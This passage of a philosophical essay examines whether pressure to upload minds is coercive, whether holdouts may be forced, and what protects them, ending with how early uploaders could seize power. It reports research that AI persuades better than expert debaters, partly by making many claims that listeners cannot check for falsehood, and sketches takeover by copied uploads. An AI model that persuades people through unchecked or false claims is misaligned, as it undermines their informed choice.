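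The philosopher Joel Feinberg thinks an offer can coerce through sheer pressure. He imagines a millionaire who will pay for an operation to save a woman's child if she becomes his mistress. The millionaire didn't make the child ill, and he gives her an option she didn't have before, but Feinberg says he still coerces her into taking it. A teaching handout on Feinberg, *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), gives his measure of the pressure on a person:

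pressure = cost of what happens if they refuse − cost of doing what the other party wants

The harm of refusing to upload and the harm of uploading both depend on the person's own values. Suppose a man rates losing his livelihood at 8 and being uploaded at 2. The pressure on him is the difference, 6. His sister is certain that uploading is death and rates it at 10, so even a threat to kill her wouldn't give her a reason to upload. This kind of pressure is therefore strongest on people who think uploading would probably work, though the firmest opponents of uploading might still lose everything by refusing.

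A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery either, and doctors rightly treat her consent as valid. So having no acceptable alternative doesn't by itself make it wrong to act on someone's consent, but it may limit what the other party can demand in return. Feinberg thinks the mother's consent protects the millionaire from a criminal charge but wouldn't let him sue her for breaking the agreement. By the same reasoning, a clinic might be entitled to upload a desperate person but not to hold the upload to twenty years of work.

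### An employer, a state and a rescuer

The accounts disagree about several ways in which people might come to upload.

| Case | Nozick | Wertheimer | Zimmerman | Olsaretti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer hires only uploads | An offer, for new applicants | Coercion only if the rule violates applicants' rights and they have no reasonable choice | Not coercion, unless the employer blocks other jobs | Not voluntary, if people upload because they have no other decent way to live |
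| A state lets services for biological people lapse | Coercion, if officials use the closures as a threat | Coercion, if people have a right to the services and officials withhold them to make people upload | Coercion, if the state keeps people from getting care in order to make them upload | Not voluntary, if people upload because they can't get care |
| A rescuer offers uploading in a catastrophe others caused | An offer | Not coercion, unless the rescuer owed them different help | Not coercion, though it may be exploitation | Not voluntary, if they upload only to stay alive |
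| A company endangers people with AI, then sells uploading | A threat, compared with a world where the company hadn't endangered them | Coercion, if endangering them was wrong | Coercion, perhaps only if the company planned it | Not voluntary, if they upload only to stay alive |

Whether the employer makes a threat or an offer may depend on whom it is talking to. A stranger who applies for a job and doesn't get it is no worse off than before. A bookkeeper who has worked there for ten years expects to keep her job, so "upload or leave" threatens her. Nozick similarly sees a threat when a dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now also demands an unpleasant favor. But Zimmerman, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, points out that a shop doesn't threaten customers by raising its prices, at least if they can shop elsewhere.

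The bookkeeper may be able to work elsewhere if only one firm has the rule. If every firm adopts it, she can't earn a living, even though each firm can say that it has merely declined to hire her. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, John Stuart Mill says that people might as well be in prison as "excluded from the means of earning their bread".

A state can pressure people to upload without coercing them under Nozick's definition, as long as it makes no threat. If a health ministry closes a hospital ward because only thirty patients still need it, it hasn't told anyone to upload. It might even close the ward gradually enough to change what people expect. After ten years without hospital care, an official's promise of excellent care to anyone who uploaded would seem generous. Nozick could reply, as he does in his example of the slave, that the promise should be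 judged against the baseline the patients would prefer. Wertheimer would ask whether the patients had a right to the ward.

Zimmerman considers a dictator who abolishes his subjects' civil liberties and then returns them one at a time in exchange for unpleasant tasks. He thinks this is coercive because the dictator took away what he now offers. A state that let services lapse and then provided them only to uploads would come close to this, especially if it also banned private clinics. But if nobody could afford to run a hospital for thirty people who hadn't uploaded, the state wouldn't be keeping them from anything feasible.

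Of the four, the rescuer is the hardest to accuse of coercion. Suppose someone else's engineered virus is spreading and a ship arrives with scanners but no vaccine. The crew didn't cause the danger, and uploading is the only help they have. Passengers who agree may have no acceptable alternative, but neither does the patient with appendicitis. Now suppose the ship also had empty cabins where people could wait out the epidemic, and the crew hid them because uploads were more profitable. On Wertheimer's account that could be coercion, since the crew would be withholding help they owed. *Coercion, compulsion, force* adds that someone who knowingly takes advantage of a third party's coercion shares the blame for it.

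### The company that sells the escape

Suppose a company builds AI that takes most people's jobs and may go on to kill them, then sells uploading as the way to stay safe. Zimmerman describes someone who throws a man into the water and offers to save him in return for his life savings. The offer is coercive, and the man's promise to pay is void. The offer would also be coercive if the boat had capsized by itself but the rescuer had removed the lifejacket beforehand. In an even closer example from Feinberg, a chemical company creates the danger that leads homeowners to "consent" to sell it their houses. Illness and poverty are usually just background circumstances when someone consents, unless the buyer wrongfully caused them.

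Defenders of "voluntary" convergence can often argue that people have an alternative or that someone else caused the danger. An applicant may find another employer, voters can replace a government, and the ship's crew didn't release the virus. The AI company can't make these arguments, because it asks for people's consent after making it dangerous for them to refuse. The case for convergence also starts from the premise that AI will displace biological people. The company can't treat this as a given and present uploading as the best response, because it is helping to make the premise true and could have protected people by not building the AI.

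According to Torres, Sam Altman warned in 2023 that the bad outcome from superintelligence was "lights out for all of us". His company, OpenAI, builds AI, and he had already recommended the merge as probably the best case. His position only partly matches that of the person who removed the lifejacket, because OpenAI doesn't sell uploading and someone can sincerely fear what they are building. An AI developer that did sell uploading would match it closely.

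One defense is that the company never intended to frighten people into uploading. Zimmerman's example of two prosecutors gives this some support. The first brings a serious charge that he thinks he can prove, and only later thinks of offering the defendant a lesser charge in return for information. The second knows his case is weak and brings the same charge to scare the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor coerces the defendant. A company that built AI to sell office software and moved into uploading years later looks more like the first.

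That may reduce the company's blame, but it doesn't entitle the company to profit. If a factory carelessly poisons a town's wells, its owners can't justify charging residents for bottled water by saying they never planned to sell it.

Another defense is that somebody would have built the AI anyway. In *Closer to One*, a short LessWrong post, amelia (2025) thinks that some group will most likely develop superintelligence, even if we should try to stop it. Ideally, in amelia's view, people would have a choice about death and about merging with AI or with each other. If superintelligence is inevitable, no single company has taken a safer world away from anyone. Zimmerman agrees that an alternative counts only if it is feasible. But he adds that an alternative doesn't become infeasible just because the person preventing it would lose by allowing it. A slave owner can free his slaves even if he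 loses a fortune. A company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that stopping would have ruined its business.

A company that sells uploading as an escape from the AI it built could say that its rivals would have built it anyway. But each rival could say the same, and people would still be in danger because of what the companies did together. Even if one company's restraint would have made no difference, that only helps to excuse building the AI, not charging people to escape from it.

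Finally, the company might say that it broke no law and acted within its rights. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights. If he is right, the dispute depends on whether a company has a right to expose people to this danger without their agreement. It is hard to see how it could have a right to risk everyone's life. Zimmerman would add that, on this approach, we must decide who was in the wrong before we can call anything coercion, so calling it coercion adds little.

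A person under this pressure may still be right to upload, just as a man who can't swim should take a rope even from the person who pushed him in. But the company couldn't cite the person's signature to show that it had treated them fairly, and it couldn't hold them to the price.

### Pressure without a coercer

There may be nobody to accuse of coercing people to upload. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only people can coerce, not circumstances. But ordinary people making their own choices can create circumstances that are as hard to resist as coercion by a person.

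Suppose a town has 100 people. Staying biological is worth 100 points to each of them if nobody uploads, and one point less for every neighbor who does, because shops close and friends move away. The person keenest to upload values being an upload at 100.5 points, the next keenest at 99.5, and so on down to 1.5.

| People already uploaded | Worth of staying | Worth of uploading to the keenest person left |
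|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 1 | 99 | 99.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.5 |

The keenest person uploads to gain half a point. Staying is now worth 99 to everyone else, which is just low enough for the next person to upload, and so on until everyone has uploaded. The average is then 51 points, down from 100, and 99 of the 100 people would have preferred that nobody had uploaded. In the earlier example of people who uploaded because they expected others to, changing their expectations could have kept them all biological. Here it wouldn't help, because the keenest person will upload whatever the neighbors do.

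Nobody in this town has threatened anyone, so there is no coercion on Nozick's account or Zimmerman's. On Olsaretti's account, the answer depends on when each person uploads. If a life worth less than 40 points is unacceptable, the first 61 people to upload still have an acceptable alternative and the last 39 have none, although all 100 would have signed the same form.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model like this in the 1970s to explain riots, and found that tiny differences between crowds could produce completely different results. Here too, if the second-keenest person had valued uploading at 98.5 instead of 99.5, only one person would have uploaded. The even spacing is artificial, and a real population would have gaps that stopped the process and clusters that sped it up. But the example suggests a modest policy could matter a lot. If the town kept enough shops and clinics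 open to reduce the loss from each departure by a fifth, only three people would upload.

Bioethicists debate a similar problem with drugs that improve performance. A cyclist may take a dangerous drug only because her rivals do, and if they all take it, they all run the risk and nobody's chance of winning improves. Sports officials respond by banning the drug and testing for it. A ban makes less sense when the benefit doesn't depend on doing better than others. If a drug prevented dementia, people would have good reason to take it even if everyone else did. Uploading could offer both kinds of benefit, since an upload might live much longer and also outcompete other people for jobs.

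The comparison with sport also has a limit. The race is fair again if every cyclist stops taking the drug, but people would still have to compete with AI if everyone stopped uploading. Suppose AI had already reduced the value of staying in the town to 30 points before anyone left. Then 71 of the 100 people would prefer uploading even if none of their neighbors did, and they would be right to resent a ban. The more of the damage AI causes by itself, the less sense it makes to blame the people who upload, and the more it matters who built the AI.

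Families could apply pressure too. Kiener reports a debate about whether strong social expectations can coerce someone into giving a kidney to a relative. A grandmother's children and grandchildren might all upload, then call every Sunday to ask when she is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count mere disapproval or emotional manipulation as coercion. It would be unfair to call her family coercive for missing her, but she might still upload only because she couldn't bear the calls.

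### Persuasion by far more capable minds

An AI, or an upload that thought much faster than people do, might be able to talk people into uploading without making it any worse to stay biological. Unlike people who give in to a threat, who usually know they have, people who fall for a misleading argument will sincerely say that they made up their own minds.

There is now good evidence that AI is better at persuasion than very persuasive people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, the persuader tried to change someone's opinion on a British political issue, and the researchers measured that opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues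 and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

AI moved opinions 6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterward, they were still about 4 points behind the AI. In the remaining experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

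The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote almost 300 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 factual claims in a conversation. When it was restricted to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. More worryingly, whether listeners thought a persuader had lied had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Someone deciding whether to upload would have to judge claims about neuroscience and consciousness that even experts can't agree on.

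An opinion about a political issue is much easier to change than a decision about one's own brain, and the participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

That is reassuring for most purposes, but destructive scanning can't be undone, and a change of mind that lasts a week is long enough for someone to go through with it. A clinic could require candidates to wait ten months and ask again. On these figures, the wait would remove about 85 percent of the effect of a single conversation. It would do much less for someone who talked to an AI every day, and the researchers say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations keep the effect going. Requiring AIs to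 write short, slow messages when discussing uploading might also help, though a much more capable mind could find other ways to persuade.

The most persuasive advocates of uploading might be uploaded relatives. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. An uploaded mother could write as fast as any AI, and her son would probably trust her. She would also know which arguments had worked on him since he was four, though it isn't clear how much that knowledge would add. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one study found messages much more persuasive when AI tailored them to the reader's psychology, while another found only a small effect. Even if she sincerely told her son that she had survived uploading, she could be wrong.

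### Don't all technologies do this?

A natural reply is that every successful technology puts pressure on people who refuse it. Once most families in a suburb own cars, local shops close and the bus service ends. Someone without a smartphone may struggle to use a bank or park a car. Few people would say that car makers or phone companies have coerced those who go without, and a society that banned every invention with this effect would hardly change.

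People are also under pressure to own cars and phones, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks pressure alone makes a choice unfree. But they can sell a car, or keep a phone in a drawer and take it out once a month to pay the rent. Destructive scanning allows no trial period or partial use, and it may kill the person who agrees to it. Non-destructive copying would be safer, but it would leave the original person under the same pressure.

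People without cars lose time and convenience, but according to advocates of uploading, people who don't upload may lose their livelihoods or their lives. The closest precedent may be farming, which spread over thousands of years until few hunter-gatherers had enough land left to live on. Some took up farming by choice, but others had their land taken. This history shows that a technology can displace nearly everyone who doesn't adopt it, but it doesn't show that everyone was free to refuse.

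The acceptable amount of pressure depends on what people are being pushed to do. A delivery firm can reasonably require its drivers to carry a phone. If it required them to have an operation with a one-in-five chance of killing them, most people would want the requirement banned, even if every driver had signed a consent form.

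## May people who refuse be forced, and what are they owed?

At least as Altman argued for it in 2017, convergence was supposed to protect people by leaving only one kind of mind, so each person's safety would depend on others converging too. Anyone who refuses stays exposed to displacement and also preserves the division between humans and machines. This gives people a reason to upload holdouts against their will, whether they care about the holdouts or only about everyone else.

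The best-known advocates present uploading as a choice. But if a plan works only when everyone uploads, its supporters may find refusals harder to accept once nearly everyone else has uploaded. Their case for forcing the rest would be weak if, as seems likely, people gain no protection from being the same kind of mind as the AIs.

Forcing people to upload would mean taking them to a hospital against their will and putting them through a procedure like the one in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*. Hayworth imagines a woman who uploads willingly in 2110. Surgeons put her under a general anesthetic and pump glutaraldehyde, a poison that fixes the proteins in her cells in place, through her blood vessels. They replace the water in her brain with plastic resin, harden the resin in an oven at 60 degrees Celsius, and scan the brain strip by strip, destroying it as they go. She wakes up in a robot body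 and goes home to her family.

### Rescuing people from their own mistake

Hayworth thinks people refuse to upload because they wrongly identify themselves with a momentary point of view, when their real self is the store of memories, skills and habits that a scan would copy. In his story about brain surgery, he considers it unrealistic that a doctor would let a patient "commit suicide over such a flimsy philosophical argument". But the doctor persuades the patient rather than operating by force.

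John Stuart Mill gives the classic argument for using force in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill says this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Many holdouts would refuse because they want to live, so if uploading preserves people, forcing them would give them what they wanted. But Mill limits the example to a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is only a risk, as there is both in staying biological among powerful AIs and in uploading, he thinks the person should be warned and then left to decide.

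Rescuers often expect to be thanked later. A faithful emulation of a volunteer would say that it had survived, but one of a holdout would wake up believing that it was a copy and that someone had killed the original. It might change its mind after a few happy years, or it might want its rescuers tried for murder. If the rescuers edited it to feel grateful, its thanks would do nothing to justify the forced upload.

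Suppose again that holdouts have a 50 percent chance of surviving if left alone, and that uploading has an 80 percent chance of preserving people. Forcing a million holdouts to upload would save 300,000 more of them on average than leaving them alone. But it would also carry a 20 percent chance of killing a million people who had refused.

Doctors may not make that trade for a patient who refuses it. Jehovah's Witnesses reject blood transfusions on religious grounds, and in many countries doctors will let a competent adult Witness die even when they are almost certain a transfusion would save her. If patients needed a good reason to refuse treatment, the right to refuse would protect only those who agreed with their doctors.

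A defender of force could reply that the Witness values something above survival, while the holdout wants to survive and has the facts wrong. The holdout might be more like a patient who refuses surgery because she believes the surgeon is an assassin. Doctors might find that her delusion makes her incapable of deciding. But the belief that a destructive scan kills people is not a delusion, since nearly a third of philosophers in the 2009 survey thought that a teletransporter would kill the person who used it.

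### Protecting everyone else

The law sometimes overrides people's control of their bodies to protect others. In 1905, the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that let Cambridge require vaccination during a smallpox outbreak. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who had refused, was fined five dollars but was not vaccinated by force.

Vaccination was compulsory in Cambridge because an unvaccinated person could catch smallpox and pass it on, whereas someone who refuses to upload has nothing to pass on. Even if holdouts endanger uploads by preserving the line between humans and machines, the danger comes from whoever would attack people on one side of it. Forcing holdouts to upload for this reason would be like forcing a religious minority to convert so that a mob would have nobody to persecute.

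Vaccination programs can also work when some people refuse. Measles stops spreading when about 95 percent of people are immune, so people who can't safely have the vaccine can be exempted. Convergence can't allow exemptions because it needs everyone.

Some holdouts might be violent. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if uploads all lived in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could kill them all. Uploads would have good reason to watch for and arrest people planning such an attack, but that wouldn't justify forcibly scanning someone who only wants to be left alone.

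The need to protect others may be a better argument for restricting uploads than for creating more of them. The essay *3. Uploading*, from a series on AI and ethics, argues that uploads would have ordinary human selfishness along with abilities no human has ever had. It calls uploading more dangerous than AI and argues that only a well-behaved superintelligence could keep enhanced uploads honest. That may be too pessimistic, but a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a biological human is a far greater danger to the human than the human is to it.

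### More welfare from the same resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be super-beneficiaries in several ways.

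If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, a digital mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, but no single meal can add nearly as many, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance. They could also give a mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once.

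An argument for forced uploading follows easily from these figures. If they are right, each holdout uses energy that could support 120 digital minds, so we could create far more happiness by uploading the holdout and giving the saved energy to others. Shulman and Bostrom don't draw this conclusion, and they warn that a naive way of respecting such minds' interests "could be disastrous for humanity".

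At present, an upload would use far more energy than a biological person. The LessWrong memo's estimate of 20,000 H100 chips for one human emulation implies about 14 megawatts, since each chip draws up to 700 watts. An average American uses about 10 kilowatts for all purposes, including heating and transport, so one upload would use as much energy as 1,400 Americans. To use 1/120 as much energy as an American, an upload would have to run on about 83 watts, which would take a 170,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom expect computing to become much cheaper, and an improvement that large may well come. But a government that forced people to upload before then to save energy would make the shortage worse.

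Running uploads faster wouldn't produce more life from the same hardware, because one mind at ten times normal speed needs about as much hardware as ten minds at normal speed and experiences as much life as all ten combined. But Shulman and Bostrom note that speed lets someone who already exists have more life, so it matters even to people who see no value in creating new minds. A holdout forced to upload could gain this extra life, if they survived.

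This argument, like Shiller's for making way for beings with better lives, doesn't favor uploads in particular. Shulman and Bostrom expect minds designed from scratch to be better at producing pleasure, partly because changing a human psyche enough to match them might destroy the person's identity. So someone who wanted the most welfare from each kilowatt would have little reason to upload people who refuse.

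The number of digital minds adds another difficulty. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse two kinds of super-beneficiary: an individual who gets more from resources than any human could, and a crowd of digital minds that outweighs humans only because it is so large. If a crowd's size strengthens its claim, anyone who wants a holdout's land can improve their case by making more copies of themselves. That seems a good reason not to let the size of a crowd decide such disputes.

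Even people who accept the welfare argument may not need to force anyone. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99 percent and leaving humans 0.01 percent. For someone who wants to maximize total welfare, the second policy is about 99.99 percent as good as the first. For ordinary humans, it might be over 90 percent as desirable as a policy that gave humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. A strict maximizer would still want the last 0.01 percent, but anyone with the slightest doubt about maximizing should be willing to leave it to humans.

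### Avoiding two classes

*3. Uploading* raises the concern that uploads will outcompete biological people so thoroughly that only "breeders" will stay biological, and even they will upload as soon as they can. A society split between immortal, brilliant uploads and poor, slow humans would be ugly, but if everyone uploaded, there would be no biological class to look down on.

Forcing holdouts to upload might just move them from the bottom of one society to the bottom of another, because there would still be classes among the uploads. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* tries to work out in detail how a society of uploads, which he calls "ems", would function. He told io9, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that it would stratify by speed. The cheapest ems would run at a thousandth of human speed, and ems that cost a billion times more would run at a million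 times human speed. That gap is much wider than the one between a billionaire and a beggar today, who can at least follow the same conversation.

The essay's own remedy is to limit the uploads. A society could forbid some of their advantages, or allow those advantages only to uploads who accept close supervision. Such limits would be hard to enforce, but they would put the burden on the people whose new powers created the problem.

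Governments have previously tried to end a division between peoples by abolishing one side of it. Canada took Indigenous children from their families and sent them to residential schools, partly so that they would stop being a separate people. The schools did terrible harm, and the children who left them didn't become equal members of the majority. Uploading would change people far more than a school could, so it might remove the difference more effectively, but that isn't an advantage if the people being changed wanted to keep the difference.

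### Killing people on a disputed theory

A holdout who believes that people are living organisms would regard forced destructive scanning as killing, and this objection matters because the holdout may well be right. The belief alone wouldn't be enough to forbid the procedure, or a drunk driver could avoid a blood test by claiming that needles steal the soul. Brenner's doubts about uploading apply whichever theory of what people are is correct, so a holdout can have grounds for refusing even if their own theory is wrong.

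If officials were 80 percent sure that people survive uploading, they would accept a 20 percent chance of committing murder each time they forced someone to upload. Contented uploads, however many there were, would not show whether the officials had been right. A government can accept some risk of killing people when it builds a road, but it doesn't choose the victims and operate on them over their objections.

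It also seems unfair for the state to choose a theory of the mind and enforce it on people's bodies. Many holdouts would probably have religious reasons, so forcing them would come close to enforcing a religion. But the state can't stay entirely out of the dispute, because it has to decide whether an upload inherits its original's house and whether to record a death.

The law already faces a milder version of this problem in defining death. Most American states count a person as dead once the whole brain has permanently stopped working, even if machines keep the heart beating. New Jersey also uses this standard but exempts people with religious objections, who are declared dead only when their heart and breathing have stopped. A government could similarly treat uploads as their originals for purposes of property and marriage without forcing anyone who doubts they would survive uploading to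 undergo it.

The same reasoning counts against banning uploading for everyone. Someone who sincerely expects to live on as an upload may see a ban as a death sentence based on someone else's philosophy. A government might have other reasons for a ban, such as danger to third parties.

### A dying planet, a secret scan and a child

Suppose the Earth will be uninhabitable in a year and no ship can take biological passengers, so anyone who stays biological will die. If forcing someone to upload can ever count as a rescue, it should in this case, because the person would lose at most a year of biological life and might gain centuries.

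It would still be wrong to force a clear-headed adult. Terminal patients also have little to lose from an experimental drug, but doctors still need their consent. The holdout may have reasons that don't depend on the odds, such as not wanting a mind with their memories to exist in somebody else's computer. But the case justifies asking them again every week, and uploading an unconscious stranger whose wishes nobody knows. If technicians can preserve a brain just after death, rescuers could also let the holdout live out the year and scan the brain afterward, which would kill nobody. Scanning would then raise much the same issue as organ donation, and even countries that presume consent to donation let people opt out.

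A secret, non-destructive scan would also avoid killing the person. A holdout might walk through a scanner disguised as an airport security gate, fly home and never learn that an upload of them woke up that afternoon. They would have lost no time and felt no pain, but someone would have copied all their memories, including other people's secrets, into a mind outside their control. In The Age of Em's *Introduction*, ems dread this kind of "mind theft" more than the death of a single copy, because a thief could torture or impoverish the stolen mind. Bostrom and Shulman think pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping.

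The secret scan also fails to achieve the purpose of convergence, because the original person is still biological and vulnerable, and humans and machines are still divided. At best, it creates a backup for someone who didn't ask for one. Whoever made the upload would owe it protection and an honest account of where it came from, even if it was delighted to exist.

Children are the hardest case, because their parents' convictions aren't theirs. Courts in the United States and Britain let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse transfusions for themselves, but order transfusions for their young children because the child is in serious danger and the treatment works. A healthy child on a habitable planet isn't in that position, so the decision about uploading can wait.

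On the dying planet, a court would have to choose between certain death and possible survival for a five-year-old with no view about personal identity. Letting the parents' theory of identity settle the choice would be hard to defend, so forced uploading seems defensible for such a child, if there is good evidence that it produces healthy young minds. A fifteen-year-old who understood the choice and refused would be much closer to an adult. The court would be acting for the five-year-old because the child can't decide, which gives it no authority over adults who can.

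### Could holdouts live on their investments?

A right to refuse uploading is of little use to people who would starve if they refused. Hanson thinks most people who refuse could avoid this. In his book *The Age of Em*, biological humans lose their jobs almost at once because ems (emulated human minds) do the same work for wages too low to feed a human. But humans live comfortably, far from the em cities, on their investments in the em economy. In a talk on the book, also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains that humans start out owning all the capital and that the economy might double every month.

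If an investment kept pace with that growth, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year, but someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. Hanson says that people who own little besides their ability to work will starve unless they arrange insurance or some form of sharing beforehand, and he recommends doing so. That group is large, since the poorer half of humanity owns only a few percent of the world's wealth. He told io9 that ems' charity toward such people might consist mainly of offering them the chance to become ems. A hungry person who didn't want to be uploaded would have no acceptable alternative to that offer.

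The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks Hanson makes the owners' position sound worse than it is. He says people who own most of the world's assets are "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", even if others vastly outnumber them. Scientific American argues instead that uploads so much smarter than humans "should figure out a way to take all the income", after which humans would die out unless the uploads gave them welfare.

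Scientific American doesn't explain how the uploads would do it, and Hanson's comparison with retirees suggests why they might not try. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his advice to think of a future among robots like choosing a country to retire in, where it matters most that the locals respect property. Anyone who robbed retirees would threaten laws that also protect everyone else.

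Caplan is very optimistic about who would be in charge, but he also makes the best argument that this arrangement wouldn't last. *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* notes that ems live through millennia in a single human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent, which implies about 100 generations a year. If *r* is the risk per generation, the chance that holdouts still have their property after *t* years is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ᵗ.

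| Risk per em generation | Still safe after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | Almost nil |
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.002% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

A thirty-year-old holdout who wants a 90 percent chance of a secure old age therefore needs institutions about 250 times safer than the ones Caplan imagines. The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk might fall as each generation grew used to the arrangement. However, the ems would also have a lasting grievance, because most of them would work hard for wages that barely covered their hardware while humans collected the dividends without working.

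Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he can say little about what happens after the age of em, which might last a year or two. His hope also depends on emulations arriving before other human-level AI. He told io9 that, at the rate of progress AI researchers had described to him, machines would need two to four centuries to match humans at most tasks. That estimate now looks far too long. If AIs built from scratch ran the economy, holdouts would depend on the goodwill of minds that had never been human and had no biological relatives.

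### What would protect them?

Holdouts would need more than their savings. The main proposals protect different things, and each depends on something that stronger minds could take away.

| Protection | What holdouts get | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | A living for people without assets | A fixed share of output, and limits on copying |
| Reserved territory | Land, air and water | Control over what uploads do outside the border |
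| Lasting option to upload | A way to change their minds | Working scanners, and hardware to live on afterward |
| Legal standing | Property, and safety from forced scans | Courts that uploads also need, and enforcers as capable as they are |

A guaranteed income for every mind would soon be worth almost nothing if minds could copy themselves freely. If the number of claimants doubled every month and the fund stayed the same size, each payment would fall to 1/4,096 of its original value within a year. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a basic income would require limits on reproduction almost immediately. A safer design would reserve a fixed share of output for biological humans, however many digital minds there were.

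The share would have to be large at first. The world produces about $120 trillion a year, so 0.01 percent of that, divided among eight billion people, comes to $1.50 each. The economy would have to grow about 33,000-fold before the same share paid everyone $50,000 a year. If output doubled every month, that would take 15 months, and most people would need another way to get food until then. Caplan puts the odds of such growth at one in a million at most, even if ems exist. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that existing humanity should control perhaps 10 percent of all resources, which would be far safer for holdouts. But uploads could object, using the welfare argument, that one human shouldn't have what would support 120 of them.

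Land of their own would protect holdouts from rising rents, and uploads might give up little by granting it. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that uploads would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". Trouble would start when uploads wanted something on the humans' land. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 but took them back in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there. A border also can't keep out heat or poisoned air, and uploads could survive the death of the natural world, so holdouts would need a say in how uploads treated the whole planet. Access to space might make holdouts easier to protect at first, since most resources are there, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society that grew rich on those resources could eventually coerce the others with little loss to itself.

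If holdouts could upload at any later time, they could correct a mistaken refusal, which removes much of the excuse for forcing them. Bostrom and Shulman include the option of "posthuman" ways of living in what everybody should get. But somebody would have to maintain the scanners for people who might not want them for fifty years. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, so an ordinary person who uploaded late might not earn enough to pay for their own hardware. The option should therefore come with enough computing to live on, at least at a slow speed. Holdouts should also keep their other protections while they wait, because taking those away would be another way of pressuring them to upload.

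All of these promises need legal backing. If Hanson is right, holdouts are safest when they use the same courts, banks and contracts as the uploads, because no upload could then rob them without threatening its own property. Special laws for holdouts would be easier to repeal. This is also a reason not to rely on reserved territory, since the more separately holdouts lived, the less anyone else would lose by breaking promises to them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest guardian AIs to help people avoid ruinous but lawful trades when dealing with extremely persuasive minds.

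Somebody would have to enforce the law against minds far more capable than any human police force. *3. Uploading* calls for a legal system run by a well-behaved superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AIs that both sides trust to enforce an agreement permanently. If uploads built the bot, holdouts would have trouble checking it for hidden flaws. One solution is for the holdouts to design the bot and the uploads to inspect it. That works only if the holdouts can still build something capable enough, so they would have to insist on it before the uploads got too far ahead.

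## Could the first uploaders impose their choices on everyone else?

People who refuse to upload can bargain for protection only while they have some leverage. The first people to upload would have abilities nobody else had, perhaps for years, and could use them to settle questions that everyone expected a say in. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, is almost certain that no emulation will take over the world, and points out that it wants to copy people who already exist. But every dictator so far has been an ordinary human being, and an uploaded dictator could also make copies of himself.

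### How a lead becomes power

Speed and copying multiply each other. If a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of one upload at 100 times human speed for six months, the copies do

1,000 × 100 × 0.5 = 50,000 person-years

of work. A company with 10,000 employees would take five years to do as much. Each copy would also have lived through fifty years, long enough to master several professions.

Early uploaders would gain most in work done inside computers, such as programming, financial trading, military planning and breaking into other people's systems. Work such as growing cells or building factories wouldn't go any faster. A thousand copies of one person would also share the same blind spots.

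In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon applies the same multiplication to a race between countries. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country had that lead in emulation and could run its uploads a thousand times faster than people think, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to work before anyone caught up.

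Power also depends on people who will carry out orders. A president who wants to ignore an election has to persuade generals, police chiefs and clerks, and any of them may refuse. An upload could fill all of those jobs with copies of itself.

### Copies that act as one body

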